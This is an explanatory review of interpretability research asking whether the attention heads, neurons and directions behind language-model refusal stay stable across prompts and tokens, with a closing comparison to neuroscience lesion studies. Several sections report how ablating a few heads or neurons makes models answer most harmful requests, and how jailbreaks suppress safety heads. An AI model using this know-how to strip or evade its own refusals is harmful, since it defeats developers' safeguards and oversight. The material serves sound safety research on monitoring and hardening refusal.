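# Whether safety-relevant components of language models stay the same across contexts and tokens

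## Components, tokens and what it means to stay the same

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. Much of the work concerns large language models, and part of the motive is safety. Developers train these models to refuse some requests and to answer others truthfully. A researcher who knew which parts of a model produce a refusal could monitor those parts for warning signs, or edit them to make the refusal harder to remove. Many published findings identify such parts, which may be a handful of attention heads, a set of neurons, or a "refusal direction", a direction in the model's internal activity that separates requests it refuses from requests it accepts.

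Most such findings rest on averages. Researchers run hundreds of prompts, measure each component's contribution at one point in the text (usually the last token of the prompt), and keep those with the highest averages. But a reply can be hundreds of tokens long, and a conversation can move to subjects that none of those prompts covered. Whether the same components still produce the behavior then is several questions, and stating them precisely requires some knowledge of how a language model runs.

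### How a language model produces text

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The usual design is the transformer. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector called the embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that most later work uses. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. The stream at any depth is therefore a plain sum:

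stream after layer *L* = embedding + all attention outputs up to *L* + all MLP outputs up to *L*

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one term and see what changes, so it makes sense to speak of one part's contribution.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It feeds the stream through many simple units, called neurons, and adds their output to the stream. A "component" is any part that a researcher can single out and intervene on, whether a head, an MLP block, a neuron or a direction in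 activation space. The models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which have two to four billion parameters, contain between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

The model runs in two phases, which *PrefillShare* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes formally. In the prefill phase, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. In the decode phase, it takes the token it has just produced as input, computes the next one, and repeats. It keeps some intermediate results for every earlier position (the keys and values that the attention heads use) so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The model uses the same weights in both phases and at every step.

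In an invented example used from here on, someone asks a model, "How do I break into my neighbour's flat?" The model replies, "I can't help with breaking into a home", and continues for a hundred tokens about locksmiths and landlords. A researcher suspects that head 3 in layer 14 (head 14.3) contributes to the refusal. The head produces an output at each of the ten or so prompt positions and at each position of the reply, and these outputs differ because the residual stream differs. A measurement at the last prompt token captures one of these roughly 110 outputs.

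### Finding a component and testing it

Attribution scores each component for its share in an outcome, which must be a number. For example, the outcome could be the probability that the reply opens with a refusal, which is 0.90 for the break-in request. An attribution method might assign most of that probability to head 14.3 and almost none to nearly every other head. Static attribution averages such scores over a dataset, or takes them at one token position, and treats the highest-scoring components as a fixed set. Per-token attribution scores the components again at each step of generation.

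The direct way to get scores is to disturb each component in turn and rerun the model. This is slow for a thousand heads and impractical for 300,000 neurons, so many studies estimate the scores instead. One of the two methods Li and Subramani use multiplies the difference in a component's activation between two inputs by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the outcome is to that activation. The method averages the gradient over points along the line between the two inputs. It scores all the components together, but the scores are approximations, so researchers still have to check them by disturbing components directly.

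The basic intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Something has to stand in the gap, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare the options. All the figures here are invented:

- Zero ablation sets the output of head 14.3 to zero, and the probability of refusal falls from 0.90 to 0.10.
- Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a thousand mixed prompts, and the probability falls to 0.30.
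- Resampling ablation substitutes the head's output on a different prompt, "How do I paint my neighbour's flat?", and the probability falls to 0.18.

The three results differ because they depend on what replaces the head's output. Zero has no special meaning in the later layers, so some of the damage may come from giving them a value that never occurs in normal use. The mean is a little more principled, but it still contains a trace of the refusal signal if any of the thousand prompts were harmful. A claim that a head "matters" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the replacement. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the choice of replacement can change which circuit a researcher recovers for the same model and task. A circuit is a small subgraph of components and connections that reproduces much of the model's performance on a task.

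Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from a second input, chosen to differ from the first in a known respect. Resampling with a carefully matched prompt is one form of it. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example from factual recall, in which a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" and checking whether the answer shifts towards "Paris" locates the components that deal with the landmark. Copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates the components that deal with the language. Patching therefore gives information only about components that the model uses differently on the two prompts. In the refusal example, the researcher copies head 14.3's output from the break-in run into the painting run, and the model then refuses to discuss paint.

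A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to detect some property, without intervening on the model. Here it might be trained on the stream at the last token of 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, and then give the break-in request a 0.97 chance of being harmful. High accuracy means the information is present in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that it does not mean the model uses that information, which may be left over from earlier processing. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with harmfulness in the training examples, such as particular words.

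### Necessity and sufficiency

Two words recur in claims about components. A set of components is necessary for a behaviour if removing the set degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the set alone can produce it. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores:

necessity = 1 − (outcome with the set ablated ÷ outcome in the intact model)

sufficiency = outcome with only the set left intact ÷ outcome in the intact model

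With the resampling figure above, head 14.3 has a necessity of 1 − 0.18/0.90 = 0.80. If every other component takes its value from the painting prompt and the model still refuses with probability 0.63, the head's sufficiency is 0.63/0.90 = 0.70. In practice, researchers average over many prompts. Removing almost anything from a network does some damage, so Li and Subramani subtract the damage caused by ablating a random set of the same size and mix of heads and MLP blocks. Without that control, a large set of components will look necessary for nearly any task.

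Neither property implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates. If a behaviour needs both A and B, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one in a run where both are broken does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking one has no visible effect because the other still works. In the second case, a researcher who only breaks components one at a time, and never restores them, will miss both.

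A test of sufficiency can also credit a component with work done by earlier layers. A head in layer 14 receives everything that the earlier layers have computed, so copying its output into another run also copies the results of their work. Patching in head 14.3 can make the model refuse a question about paint even if layers 5 to 10 did all the work of recognising burglary. A successful patch also doesn't show that the component is the mechanism for the behaviour, though people often claim it does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that the experiment identifies one way to change the output on average, that other ways may work equally well, and that whether the output would have changed without this component is a separate, counterfactual question. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once,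 and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

### Measuring overlap, and why the scale rarely reaches 1

Testing whether components recur means comparing two sets of them, usually with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components the sets share divided by the number of distinct components across both. Suppose attribution picks out heads 14.3, 15.1, 18.8 and 20.2 on the break-in request, and heads 14.3, 15.1, 21.5, 23.0, 25.7 and 26.1 on a request for help forging a prescription. The sets share two heads and contain eight distinct heads between them, so the index is 2/8 = 0.25.

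Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. Sets of different sizes can't score 1, even when one contains the other. Their intersection is at most as large as the smaller set, and their union is at least as large as the larger one, so the maximum score is the smaller size divided by the larger. For sets of four and six heads, the maximum is 0.67, reached when all four heads are among the six.

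In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied heads that copy information from the prompt into the reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.97 of the 1,024 heads were doing this at any one step. They compared these active heads with a fixed list of the 20 heads that do it most on average, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. The score was 0.35. The highest possible score for sets of those sizes is about 0.65, and two random sets would score below 0.01. When the fixed list grew to 100 heads, the score fell to 0.12, but the highest possible score also fell, to 0.13. A score of 0.1236 requires that, on average, at least 12.4 of the roughly 13 active heads were on the list, assuming both averages run over the same steps. Lin and colleagues instead took the fall as a sign that even the longer list misses most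 of the active heads. This comparison can't show whether a smaller group of heads rotates from token to token within those hundred. The overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared heads by the size of the smaller set, has a maximum of 1 whatever the set sizes.

### Four questions in one

After training, a model's weights stay the same unless someone trains it further or edits them. An attention head therefore has the same weight matrices at the first token of a conversation as at the ten-thousandth. But the components that contribute most to the model's output can vary with the input, because the same matrices can produce a large output for one input and a negligible one for another.

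This makes identity simpler here than in comparisons between models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what it would mean for two different models to have "the same" circuit. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so nothing ties head 14.3 in one model to head 14.3 in another, and Trott has to look for correspondences in properties such as function, position, and when a circuit forms during training. Within a single model, the label is enough to identify a head. It does not specify what the head is doing, however, and the question of whether a head stays the same can mean any of four things.

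In the invented model, the component that matters most changes during the reply. Head 14.3 has a large output at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts "I", and at the position after that. By the time the reply reaches "breaking", the output of head 14.3 is close to zero, and head 17.9 accounts for most of the effect that keeps the reply a refusal. Static attribution at the last prompt token misses this change, which per-token attribution can detect.

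When the model is given another prompt, asking how to forge a prescription, head 14.3 produces the same large output at the last prompt token. Researchers use "consistency" to mean how far the same components recur across individual examples of a task. Consistency is independent of what happens at later tokens. Even if a study found head 14.3 active at the last prompt token in all of ten thousand prompts, that would not show whether the head is active at the third word of the reply.

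Whether another component can replace head 14.3 depends on the request. Ablating the head on the break-in request makes the model comply, so no other component compensated for the loss. On the prescription request, the model still refuses after the ablation because head 19.6, which had been almost inactive, now produces a similar output. A head can therefore be active on every request but necessary for only some of them. Biologists use the word degeneracy when structurally different elements can perform the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues apply the term to circuits, having found structurally different ones that perform the same function on a simple copying task. Similarly, Barez and colleagues note that finding one direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal does not show that it is the only way the model represents refusal.

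The last question is whether the component's activity still means the same thing. Suppose someone pastes in a news report about a burglary and asks for a summary. Head 14.3 has as large an output as it did on the break-in request, but the model writes the summary. Ablating the head here does not affect the model's willingness to answer, but it makes the summary vague about the crime. In this context the activity is associated with the subject of burglary, and the later layers do not turn it into a refusal. Interpretability researchers have long known of neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which they call polysemantic. Barez and colleagues use the same test as the one applied here, intervening in each context to see which behaviour changes. An alarm triggered by large outputs from head 14.3 would flag both the break-in request and the harmless request for a summary.

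## How safety-relevant heads, neurons and directions are located

The researcher in the invented example already suspected head 14.3. In real studies, researchers start without a candidate and have to search about a thousand heads. Several groups have done this since 2024, and they report that refusal depends on a surprisingly small part of the model.

Researchers report that when they remove the highest-scoring components, a model that used to refuse nearly every harmful request starts to answer many of them, while removing random components changes little. The damaged model still does fairly well on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, so the removal seems to affect mainly refusal. Mostly the same components score highest on a second set of harmful requests. If these findings are right, developers know which parts of a model to monitor and which to reinforce. But each research group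 scored components differently, and how well the findings apply to other prompts and later tokens depends on what each score was computed from.

### Scoring a head by removing it

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, made an early version of the case. They studied two chat models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, which have 1,024 heads each, and used three public collections of harmful requests. They call their basic score Ships (Safety Head Important Score). It compares the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply with and without a given head:

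Ships(request, head) = KL(probabilities in the intact model ‖ probabilities with the head ablated)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. Suppose the intact model opens its reply with "I" (as in "I can't") with probability 0.90, "Sorry" with 0.05 and "Sure" with 0.05. Removing one head changes these to 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, a divergence of 0.86. Removing another changes them to 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. The divergence is again 0.86, although the model has only swapped one refusal for another. Zhou and colleagues accept this ambiguity because chat models word their refusals very similarly, so a model that departs from the usual opening is probably moving towards compliance. They then check this by letting the ablated model write up to 128 tokens.

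Ships scores only one token to save compute time. Its developers estimate that methods that generate a full reply for every ablated head would take about 850 hours on a high-end GPU, compared with 6 hours for Ships.

Removing the top-scoring head for each request raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 answered from 4% to 64% on average, and the share that Vicuna answered from 27% to 55%. These percentages are rough, because a reply counted as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases, some as ordinary as "However". The results show that a single head can matter a great deal, but not that the same head matters each time, because the head was chosen separately for each request.

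To find heads that matter across a whole collection, they use a second version of the score. It takes one vector per request from the model's top layer and stacks the vectors into a matrix. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to extract the main patterns in a matrix, then gives the leading patterns among the requests, once for the intact model and once with the head ablated. The score adds up the angles between the two sets of patterns:

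Ships(collection, head) = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φᵣ

A high total means that removing the head changes how the model represents the requests relative to one another. Each head has only one total for the entire collection, so the total cannot identify which requests' representations changed.

Since heads may work together, Zhou and colleagues also search for groups, using an algorithm called Sahara. It starts with the highest-scoring head, scores the others again with that head removed, adds the highest-scoring one to the group, and repeats until the group reaches a set size, usually no more than five. In Llama-2, removing a group of three heads, which hold about 0.018% of the model's parameters, raised the share of harmful requests answered to 72%. An earlier method altered about 5% of the parameters to reach 73%.

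Removing each of Llama-2's 1,024 heads on its own made almost no difference in most cases. The few heads whose removal did make a difference were the same on two different collections of requests, which is evidence for a stable set of safety-relevant heads.

Which heads count as safety heads, however, depends on how they are ablated. Zhou and colleagues used two methods. The first removes a head's ability to attend to some tokens more than others, and the second removes most of what the head adds to the residual stream. In Llama-2, the ten highest-scoring heads under the first method overlap very little with the ten under the second. The top heads under the first method were fairly consistent across collections, and when they were ablated, the share of requests the model answered rose by 63 to 68 percentage points. The top heads under the second method varied more between collections, and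 ablating them had almost no effect (0 to 2 points). In Vicuna the contrast was weaker, and on one collection it disappeared.

They also varied the context in two side experiments. One restored Llama-2's official format and system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. They had left out the system prompt when scoring the heads because it adds some protection of its own. With the format and prompt restored, the intact model answered none of the harmful requests and the ablated model answered more than 30%. Ablating the heads therefore still weakened the model's refusals, but less than it had without the system prompt.

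In the other experiment, each reply began as if the model had agreed to help. The intact Llama-2 often stopped complying partway through and answered only 35% of the requests in AdvBench, one of the three collections. With the safety heads ablated, it answered 68%. So heads that the researchers found by looking at the start of a reply also affect the rest of it. This does not show that the heads are active at later tokens, since the ablation also covered the prompt, and every later token draws on what the model stored there.

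### Scoring a head by what it writes

Another way to rank heads is to look at what each one adds to the residual stream. This needs a yardstick, and the usual one is the refusal direction, which comes from work in 2024 on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. At layer *l*:

r(*l*) = mean activation over harmful prompts − mean activation over harmless prompts

Researchers normally read the activations at the end of the prompt and, for each layer, calculate a direction by subtracting the mean activation for harmless prompts from the mean for harmful ones. They keep the direction that has the clearest effect on refusal in further tests. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common, such as being instructions in English. Averaging merges all the harmful prompts, even if different kinds of request have their own directions.

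Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, use this direction to score heads. For each harmful prompt they take a head's output O at the last token and measure how far it extends along r:

score = |O · r| ÷ ‖r‖

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with a mean of (4, 2) over harmful prompts and (1, 2) over harmless ones. Then r is (3, 0). A head that outputs (2, 5) scores 6/3 = 2, and one that outputs (−4, 1) scores 12/3 = 4. The second head ranks higher even though it pushes the stream away from refusal, because the formula drops the sign.

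Huang and colleagues applied the score to 50 AdvBench prompts in four models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen and Qwen-2. They ranked the heads separately for each prompt, and removing a moderate number of that prompt's top heads made harmful replies much more common. The experiment shows that a small share of the heads matters on any one prompt, but not whether removing the same heads for every prompt would have as large an effect.

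They counted how often each head in Llama-2 ranked among the 50 highest-scoring heads for a prompt. At least four heads, all in the middle layers, made the top 50 on all 50 prompts. If the 50 heads for each prompt were drawn at random from the model's 1,024, a head would appear on two or three prompts on average. The other three models showed a similar concentration. This is the best evidence in the head-scoring studies that the same components recur from prompt to prompt, because it is based on individual prompts rather than an average over them.

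It has limits all the same. The count covers only harmful prompts, so a head that writes just as much along r when someone asks for a soup recipe would also have made all 50 lists. And the prompts are all short, plainly worded requests. When Huang and colleagues turned to jailbreaks, prompts that attackers write to get round a model's refusals, the combined score of the eight highest-scoring heads fell. Different attacks lowered different heads, and under one attack one of the heads scored higher than it had on the original requests. (They take the concentration to be a weakness, and go on to train models to spread refusal over more heads.)

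Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, measure activations over the reply rather than the prompt. They use 51 pairs of minimally different prompts, like "How do I burgle my neighbour's flat?" and "How do I paint my neighbour's flat?" The model typically refuses the first and answers the second. To find the refusal direction, they average the residual stream over all the tokens of the refusal and subtract its average over all the tokens of the helpful answer. They score each head by averaging its output over the reply and projecting that average onto the refusal direction, keeping the sign. They call high-scoring heads "refusal heads" and neurons that score highly on the same measure "safety neurons".

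Two studies can therefore both report heads aligned with the refusal direction but use different vectors. Huang and colleagues' direction reflects the request, before any reply exists. The direction Chu and colleagues use reflects the text of the refusal, so it will also pick up other differences between an apology and a set of instructions, such as vocabulary and tone.

### Learning the whole set at once

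Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, do without individual scores. They attach an on/off switch to every component and train all the switches together by gradient descent. In its general form, the method looks for the settings that minimise

difference from the full model's output + λ × number of components left on

where λ sets the price of keeping a component. For refusal, they train two sets of switches: one for a small subnetwork that refuses, and one for a large remainder that has lost the ability to. Each switch has a single setting, which applies at every token and on every prompt. A head that matters only at the first token, or only for requests about fraud, still has to be either in or out.

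Using 100 training examples, researchers found a set of 3.03% of the heads (about 31) and 0.79% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Without this set, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 0.8% to 96.9%. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents that was not used in training, the share rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.7% to 64.2%. Results for Qwen3-8B were similar. The AgentHarm result matters most here because it shows that much of the model's refusal depends on the same set even for requests unlike those used to find it.

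The evidence that the circuit is also sufficient is weaker. Yu and colleagues switched off everything in Llama-3.1-8B except a subnetwork with 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, and the model gave no harmful replies. But a network that has lost 98% of its parts may give no harmful replies because it can no longer write coherently. Yu and colleagues themselves attribute a rate of zero in another of their experiments to the model's collapse. The sufficiency result also comes from a different set of components than the necessity result, since the subnetwork has about three heads and the set whose removal broke refusal has 31.

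The result also depends on the unit of search. When Yu and colleagues let the method switch off only whole heads, it removed 8.89% of them and raised the rate of harmful replies to just 60.2%. When it could switch off only neurons, it removed 0.32% of them and raised the rate to 96.1%. They count any single output of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those inside attention, so this result does not show that refusal sits in the MLP blocks. But the search over heads alone would make refusal look more spread out and harder to remove than the search over neurons alone.

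### Detecting harm and writing refusal

Huang and colleagues point out that Sahara finds the important heads mainly in the early layers, while their own method finds them in the middle and upper layers. Both may be right. Sahara takes away a head's choice of tokens, which should do the most damage to heads that pick out the dangerous word in a request. Huang and colleagues' method uses projection onto a refusal direction, which favours heads that act on that information later.

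Chu and colleagues tested for such a division of labour in six models with four to eight billion parameters. To find "detection heads", they measured how much more each head attends from the last prompt token to the word that makes a request harmful than to its harmless counterpart, averaged over the pairs. These heads were mostly in the early and middle layers. Removing them reduced the refusal heads' output, and removing the safety neurons reduced it further, but removing the same number of random components had little effect.

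Chu and colleagues then swapped the detection heads' outputs between the two prompts of a pair. In five of the six models, giving the harmful run the neutral outputs closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in refusal-head activity between the two runs, while giving the neutral run the harmful outputs closed 39.4% to 70.6%. The detection heads therefore influence the refusal heads, but in these models at least 65% of the gap remained when the detection heads carried no sign of harm. Inserting the signal had a larger effect than removing it, as would be expected if a model had several routes from harm to refusal and any one of them was enough. In Llama-3, the sixth model, the swaps closed only 0.7% and 18.2% of the gap, and Chu and colleagues suggest that its pathway is more diffuse or partly bypasses these heads.

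A search confined to heads may also miss the components that write most of the refusal. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model and the assistant that its developer made from it by further training. They read the residual stream at intermediate layers as if it were the final one, and calculate

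refusal evidence = log(total weight on refusal words) − log(total weight on compliance words)

where the weights are the exponentials of the model's raw scores for each word. A block "writes refusal" to the extent that this number rises when the block adds its output, and rises more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. In all 18 assistants, the MLP blocks wrote more refusal than the attention heads did. The last quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 64% of the positive MLP writing, compared with 23% in the base models. Probes on the attention outputs could already tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in the base models, and the further training did not systematically improve them.

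An experiment by Zhou and colleagues fits this account. They replaced only the aligned model's attention weights with those of its base model, and the model stayed almost as safe as before. Both results suggest that much of what the safety heads do was in place before refusal training.

Weng and colleagues also studied six reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The MLP blocks contributed little to refusal at the points sampled within the reasoning, but a great deal at the position just before the first word of the answer. In a model that answers straight away, that position is the last prompt token, where Huang and colleagues took their readings, but in a reasoning model the last prompt token may come hundreds of tokens too early to show this contribution. Part of the increase is due to the measure, which tracks support for refusal words as the next word,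 and refusal words seldom come next in the middle of a chain of reasoning. Whether the model will refuse could therefore be determined well before the measure detects it.

### What the averages leave out

The methods differ in what they read and what they average, and each holds something fixed that varies in ordinary use.

| Method | Where it reads | What it averages over | What it holds fixed |
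|---|---|---|---|
| Ships for one request (Zhou and colleagues) | Probabilities for the first reply token | Nothing | Token position; no system prompt |
| Ships for a collection, and Sahara (Zhou and colleagues) | One top-layer vector per request | All requests in a harmful collection | One reading per request; no system prompt |
| Refusal direction | End of the prompt | All harmful prompts, and all harmless ones | One direction for every kind of request |
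| Projection score (Huang and colleagues) | Last prompt token | Nothing; ranks 50 prompts separately | Token position; the direction; no system prompt |
| Detection heads (Chu and colleagues) | Attention from the last prompt token | 51 prompt pairs | Token position; minimal differences in wording |
| Refusal heads and safety neurons (Chu and colleagues) | All reply tokens | The reply, then the 51 pairs | One score for the whole reply |
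| Learned switches (Yu and colleagues) | The model's output | 100 training examples | One setting for all tokens and prompts |

None of these methods scores components over a multi-turn conversation. All the head and neuron rankings come from open models with four to eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

An average score can hide large differences between requests, as in this invented example. A researcher tests three heads on ten harmful requests, six about burglary and four about fraud. The intact model refuses each request with probability 0.90. A head's score on a request is the drop in that probability when the researcher ablates the head.

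| Head | Drop on each of six burglary requests | Drop on each of four fraud requests | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| 20.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 9.7 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

Head 12.5 has the highest average contribution, but it contributes nothing on four requests out of ten. Ablating the head leaves the probability of refusal at 0.10 for every burglary request and still 0.90 for every fraud request. The average falls from 0.90 to 0.42, so a paper could truthfully report that removing one head more than halves refusal, even though no request has a probability near 0.42.

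If the researcher keeps the two heads with the highest averages as "the safety heads", head 9.7 is left out, although it has the largest effect of the three on fraud requests. With four requests about burglary and six about fraud, the averages for heads 12.5 and 9.7 would swap, and head 12.5 would be left out instead, even though the model was the same. The researcher could also count how many requests put each head in the top two, much as Huang and colleagues did with their lists of 50. Head 20.1 is in the top two for all ten requests, head 12.5 for six and head 9.7 for four.

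Averaging over the tokens of a reply has the same effect. If a head adds 20 units along the refusal direction at each of the first two tokens of a 40-token reply and nothing after that, its mean is 1 unit per token, the same as for a head that adds 1 unit at every token.

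## What neuroscience learned about locating functions

Neuroscientists also look for the parts of a system that produce a behaviour, and they too average their results over trials and usually over people. They have disagreed for two centuries about what the results show. In the early 1800s, the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall divided the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into organs for 27 mental faculties and claimed to read their sizes from bumps on the skull. The physiologist Marie Jean Pierre Flourens argued instead that every area of the cortex contributes to every function. Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, suggest that the methods scientists have used since then helped to entrench Gall's view that different areas have different functions.

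### What a lesion shows

The oldest evidence comes from brain damage. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca described a patient with damage to the left frontal lobe who had lost almost all his speech but still understood much of what he heard. Carl Wernicke linked damage further back, in the left temporal lobe, to fluent but incoherent speech and poor comprehension. In the 20th century, surgeons removed most of the hippocampus and some nearby tissue from a patient known as H.M., who afterwards had great difficulty forming new memories.

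*How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) explains why lesion cases are still such important evidence. A brain scan shows that an area is active during a task, while a lesion shows what happens without the area. But strokes are not randomly assigned, so a patient may have had other problems before the injury. The brain also adapts afterward.

A single deficit doesn't establish much, because damage almost anywhere may impair the hardest task first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs one function and spares another, and a second lesion does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses Broca's and Wernicke's areas as the standard example. With invented scores, a patient with damage to Broca's area might get 30% on a test of producing sentences and 90% on a test of understanding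 them, perhaps only because the production test is harder. But if a patient with damage to Wernicke's area gets 90% on production and 30% on comprehension, difficulty can't explain both results.

Studies of refusal in language models often show only half of a double dissociation. Yu and colleagues' ablation removed almost all refusal but did little damage to the model's general knowledge. Refusal may depend on those components in particular, or it may be easier to disrupt than general knowledge. Finding another set of components whose removal sharply lowers the knowledge score but leaves refusal intact would help distinguish these explanations.

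Even a double dissociation may be weak evidence of where a function is located. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a long-standing literature in which double dissociations appear in artificial neural networks that have no separate modules. *From Action to Cognition* includes the defence that lesion studies mainly aim to identify the parts of a mental ability, and that these parts need not each occupy one area of the brain. Lesion studies can then still be useful to psychology, but a developer who wants to monitor or edit a component needs to know where it is.

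In the 1920s, the American psychologist Karl Lashley ran the best-known experiments supporting the distributed view. He trained rats to run mazes, removed different amounts of cortex from different places, and found that their performance depended much more on how much he had removed than on where. He concluded that, within limits, one part of the cortex could do the work of another. Critics pointed out that a rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell or the feel of its own movements. A small cut may take away one of these and a large cut several, so Lashley's results are also what one would expect if the cortex has specialised areas and more than one of them can guide a rat through a maze.

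### Several routes to one function

Degeneracy is when different structures do the same job. *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function* (Seghier and Price, 2018) takes this definition from Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001) and applies it to people who perform the same task in different ways. The textbook example is the genetic code, where the three-letter sequences UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG all specify the amino acid serine, so a mutation in the last letter does not change the protein.

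In engineering, redundancy means having the same part twice. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper about the immune system, contrasts a boat with sails and oars (degeneracy) with one that has twin engines (redundancy). Bad fuel stops both engines, but a boat with no wind for its sails can still be rowed.

Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, complain that people often confuse the two, and they propose a measure for each. They model the brain as holding beliefs about the hidden causes, *s*, of what it observes. If P(*s*) is the belief before an observation and Q(*s*) the belief after it, then

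degeneracy = −Σ Q(*s*) log₂ Q(*s*)

redundancy = Σ Q(*s*) log₂ [Q(*s*) ÷ P(*s*)]

The first is the entropy of the later belief, which is high when many causes could have produced the same outcome. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity behind the Ships score, and measures how far the belief had to move. The paper's example is lifting a cup. If we know only that the cup went up, and either hand was equally likely to have lifted it, degeneracy is 1 bit, the maximum for two causes. If we instead see the right hand lift it, someone who had thought both hands equally likely has to revise that belief by 1 bit, while someone who had given the right hand a probability of 0.99, because it was nearer, revises by about 0.01 bits.

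Redundancy here means inefficiency, whereas in engineering it means having a backup, such as a second engine. The engineering sense is easier to apply to language models because it requires only a comparison of parts, not agreement about what the model believes. But both quantities in the formulas depend on what the system observes, so what is redundant in one context may not be redundant in another, and this also holds for language models.

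Reading aloud shows how degeneracy misleads people who study lesions. A reader can recognise a whole word and recall how it sounds, or can convert the letters to sounds by rule. Either route works for "ship". The rules give the wrong answer for "yacht", and nobody can recognise "blint" as a whole word because it isn't one. In an idealised reader, damage would have these effects:

| Damage | "ship" | "yacht" | "blint" |
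|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Whole-word route | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Letter-to-sound route | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Both routes | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

A clinician who tests only words like "ship" will find nothing wrong with either of the patients who have lost one route. This does not show that the damaged tissue had been idle. It may have worked alongside the other route every time the patient read "ship", been ready to take over if that route failed, or done work that only "yacht" or "blint" would reveal. Adding those two words to the test reveals a double dissociation, because each patient fails on a different one. Whether a region is necessary thus depends on the item as well as the person, and an average over mostly regular words would hide this.

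*Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* (Price and Friston, 2002) points out that if two sufficient systems are both active in a healthy reader, a scan can't reveal that either would have been enough. A study of patients with damage to one system can also miss the degeneracy, because they may perform normally. Price and Friston propose alternating between the two methods and scanning patients as well as healthy people. If a patient with a damaged whole-word route still reads "ship", a scan may show which regions now support reading. Researchers can then test whether those regions are needed by studying patients who have lost them as well as the whole-word route. Seghier and Price cite lesion studies which found, as expected, that damage to two reading pathways harms reading more than damage to one.

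Partial damage to two systems can impair performance more than the complete loss of one. In *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021) built a computer model that repeats spoken words using either a preferred system or a less practised alternative. When they disconnected the preferred system completely, the model switched to the alternative. When they partly damaged both, performance over 1,000 trials suffered much more, and the model had trouble settling on either one. Because the model is based on one theory of the brain, it shows only what could happen in patients.

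Neuroscientists once hoped to combine lesion and scan evidence, using lesions to identify the areas a function needs and scans to identify the areas sufficient for it. Genon and colleagues describe a kind of mourning in the field after degeneracy undermined this plan, and quote the conclusion that "there may be no necessary and sufficient brain area" for any function. One reason is that if either of two systems can do a job, neither is necessary. The other is that areas work by exchanging signals with other areas, so no area is sufficient on its own.

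Some functions do have particular areas they can't work without. Damage to the early visual areas, for example, produces blind spots in predictable places. Functions that show degeneracy can still be described precisely. Further lesions can test the claim that reading "ship" requires either the whole-word route or the letter-to-sound route, although a list of the reading areas couldn't express that claim.

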